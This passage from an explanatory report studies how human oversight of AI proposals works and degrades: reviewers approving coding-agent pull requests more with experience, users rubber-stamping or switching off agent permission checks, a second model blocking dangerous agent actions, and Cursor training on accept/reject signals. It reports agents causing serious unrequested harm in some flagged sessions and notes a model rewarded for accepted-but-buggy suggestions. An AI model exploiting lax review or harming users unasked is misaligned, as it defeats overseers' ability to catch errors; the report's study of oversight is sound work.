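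The developers interviewed were experienced, heavy users at well-funded companies, and the interviews predate the current generation of agents. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may need to monitor them more closely than the interviewees did.

### More approvals and fewer comments

Overseers' reviews might become sharper or more careless with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The table compares the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews with the last tenth.

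| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When the researchers split each reviewer's history into halves, 52% of reviewers approved more in the second half and 28% approved less. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues rather than slower reading.

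They argue that reviewers had become used to approving. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, so size doesn't explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

That last pattern is weaker evidence than it appears. Reviewers write comments largely to point out problems, so someone who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. Better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

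In a statistical model that included both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, approvals rose with experience but hardly at all with the date. This suggests that general improvement in the agents doesn't fully explain the rise. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case approvals would rise even if the agent and the level of scrutiny stayed the same.

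### From approving each step to interrupting

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Users approved 97% of commands and 61% of plans. By the measure of information used earlier for verdicts, a decision about a command therefore carries about 0.19 bits on average, and a decision about a plan carries about 0.96, or about five times as much. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and some users may reject a plan just to request a change that others would make by editing it.

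A quarter of interactive sessions start with the agent's permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees said that repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on several of its plans. In this form of binary review, a second model checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. Anthropic supports the change with a planted-command test, in which paid testers did far worse than the automatic check, and with records of real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic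 review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product decision it had already made.

Users who stop approving each step may still be overseeing the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on data that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves every command has less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent at the next request. An interruption usually comes with new instructions, so a developer can learn more from it than from another click on "approve". But users have to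 notice that something is going wrong before they can interrupt, and the figures don't include the times when nobody noticed.

### A product that learns from accept and reject

Some companies train models on verdicts alone, at a very large scale. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the company uses these responses for reinforcement learning. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

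The model gets a reward for each suggestion that programmers accept and a penalty for each one they reject. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. LookOut used the same kind of threshold to decide whether to create an appointment, but Tab's model learns to estimate the chance from programmers' responses.

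The method needs responses to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version, collects data on it and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. Misra and colleagues' theory of learning from edits also supports using fresh data.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. Verdicts work well for training a model to do this, because the training requires only a record of whether each suggestion was welcome. They are less suited to teaching it what to write in place of a bad suggestion.

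A large number of verdicts can partly make up for how little information each one carries. At a 25% acceptance rate, a verdict carries about 0.81 bits. An edit that picks one of 500 equally likely changes carries about 9 bits, as much as 11 verdicts. Tab users supply verdicts without any extra work, but a shop that sends a few emails a week could never collect enough to learn this way. Rejecting a bad suggestion also takes a programmer almost no effort, while rejecting a plan or a long email means waiting for another or writing it from scratch.

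Accepted suggestions can still be wrong. A programmer may accept one and fix it a minute later, or accept a bug without noticing. A model trained only on the programmer's initial decision to accept would get the full reward in both cases.

### What an edit log leaves out

An exchange about a stomach infection in the Dutch study shows that a single edit can combine several kinds of change. The AI drafted a reply saying that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and advising the patient to send a stool sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, named the test, explained what the doctors might do if the result was high, and closed with good wishes.

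The change from three weeks to four could affect the test result, but a count of changed words gives most of the weight to the good wishes, which are a matter of style. One of the Dutch study's measures, the "percentage of words adjusted", compares only the lengths of the two texts, so replacing "three" with "four" would count as no change. A model trained on many such edits would probably learn to add good wishes first, because clinicians add them to replies on every subject, while advice about norovirus rarely comes up.

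People also choose which proposals to edit, so comparing edited drafts with discarded ones can't show what editing achieved. A hospital could find out more by hiding the AI's draft for a random sample of messages and comparing those replies with the rest. To learn about errors as well, it would need other doctors to check both sets of replies, including those sent almost as the AI wrote them.

A log can also record how long a proposal was open and whether the person scrolled to the end, so a developer can at least exclude text that nobody could have read. To separate taste from error, the software could ask the editor to mark each change as a factual correction, a missing point or a matter of style. That would take a few seconds per edit, and busy people might soon click the first option every time, as they do with permission requests.
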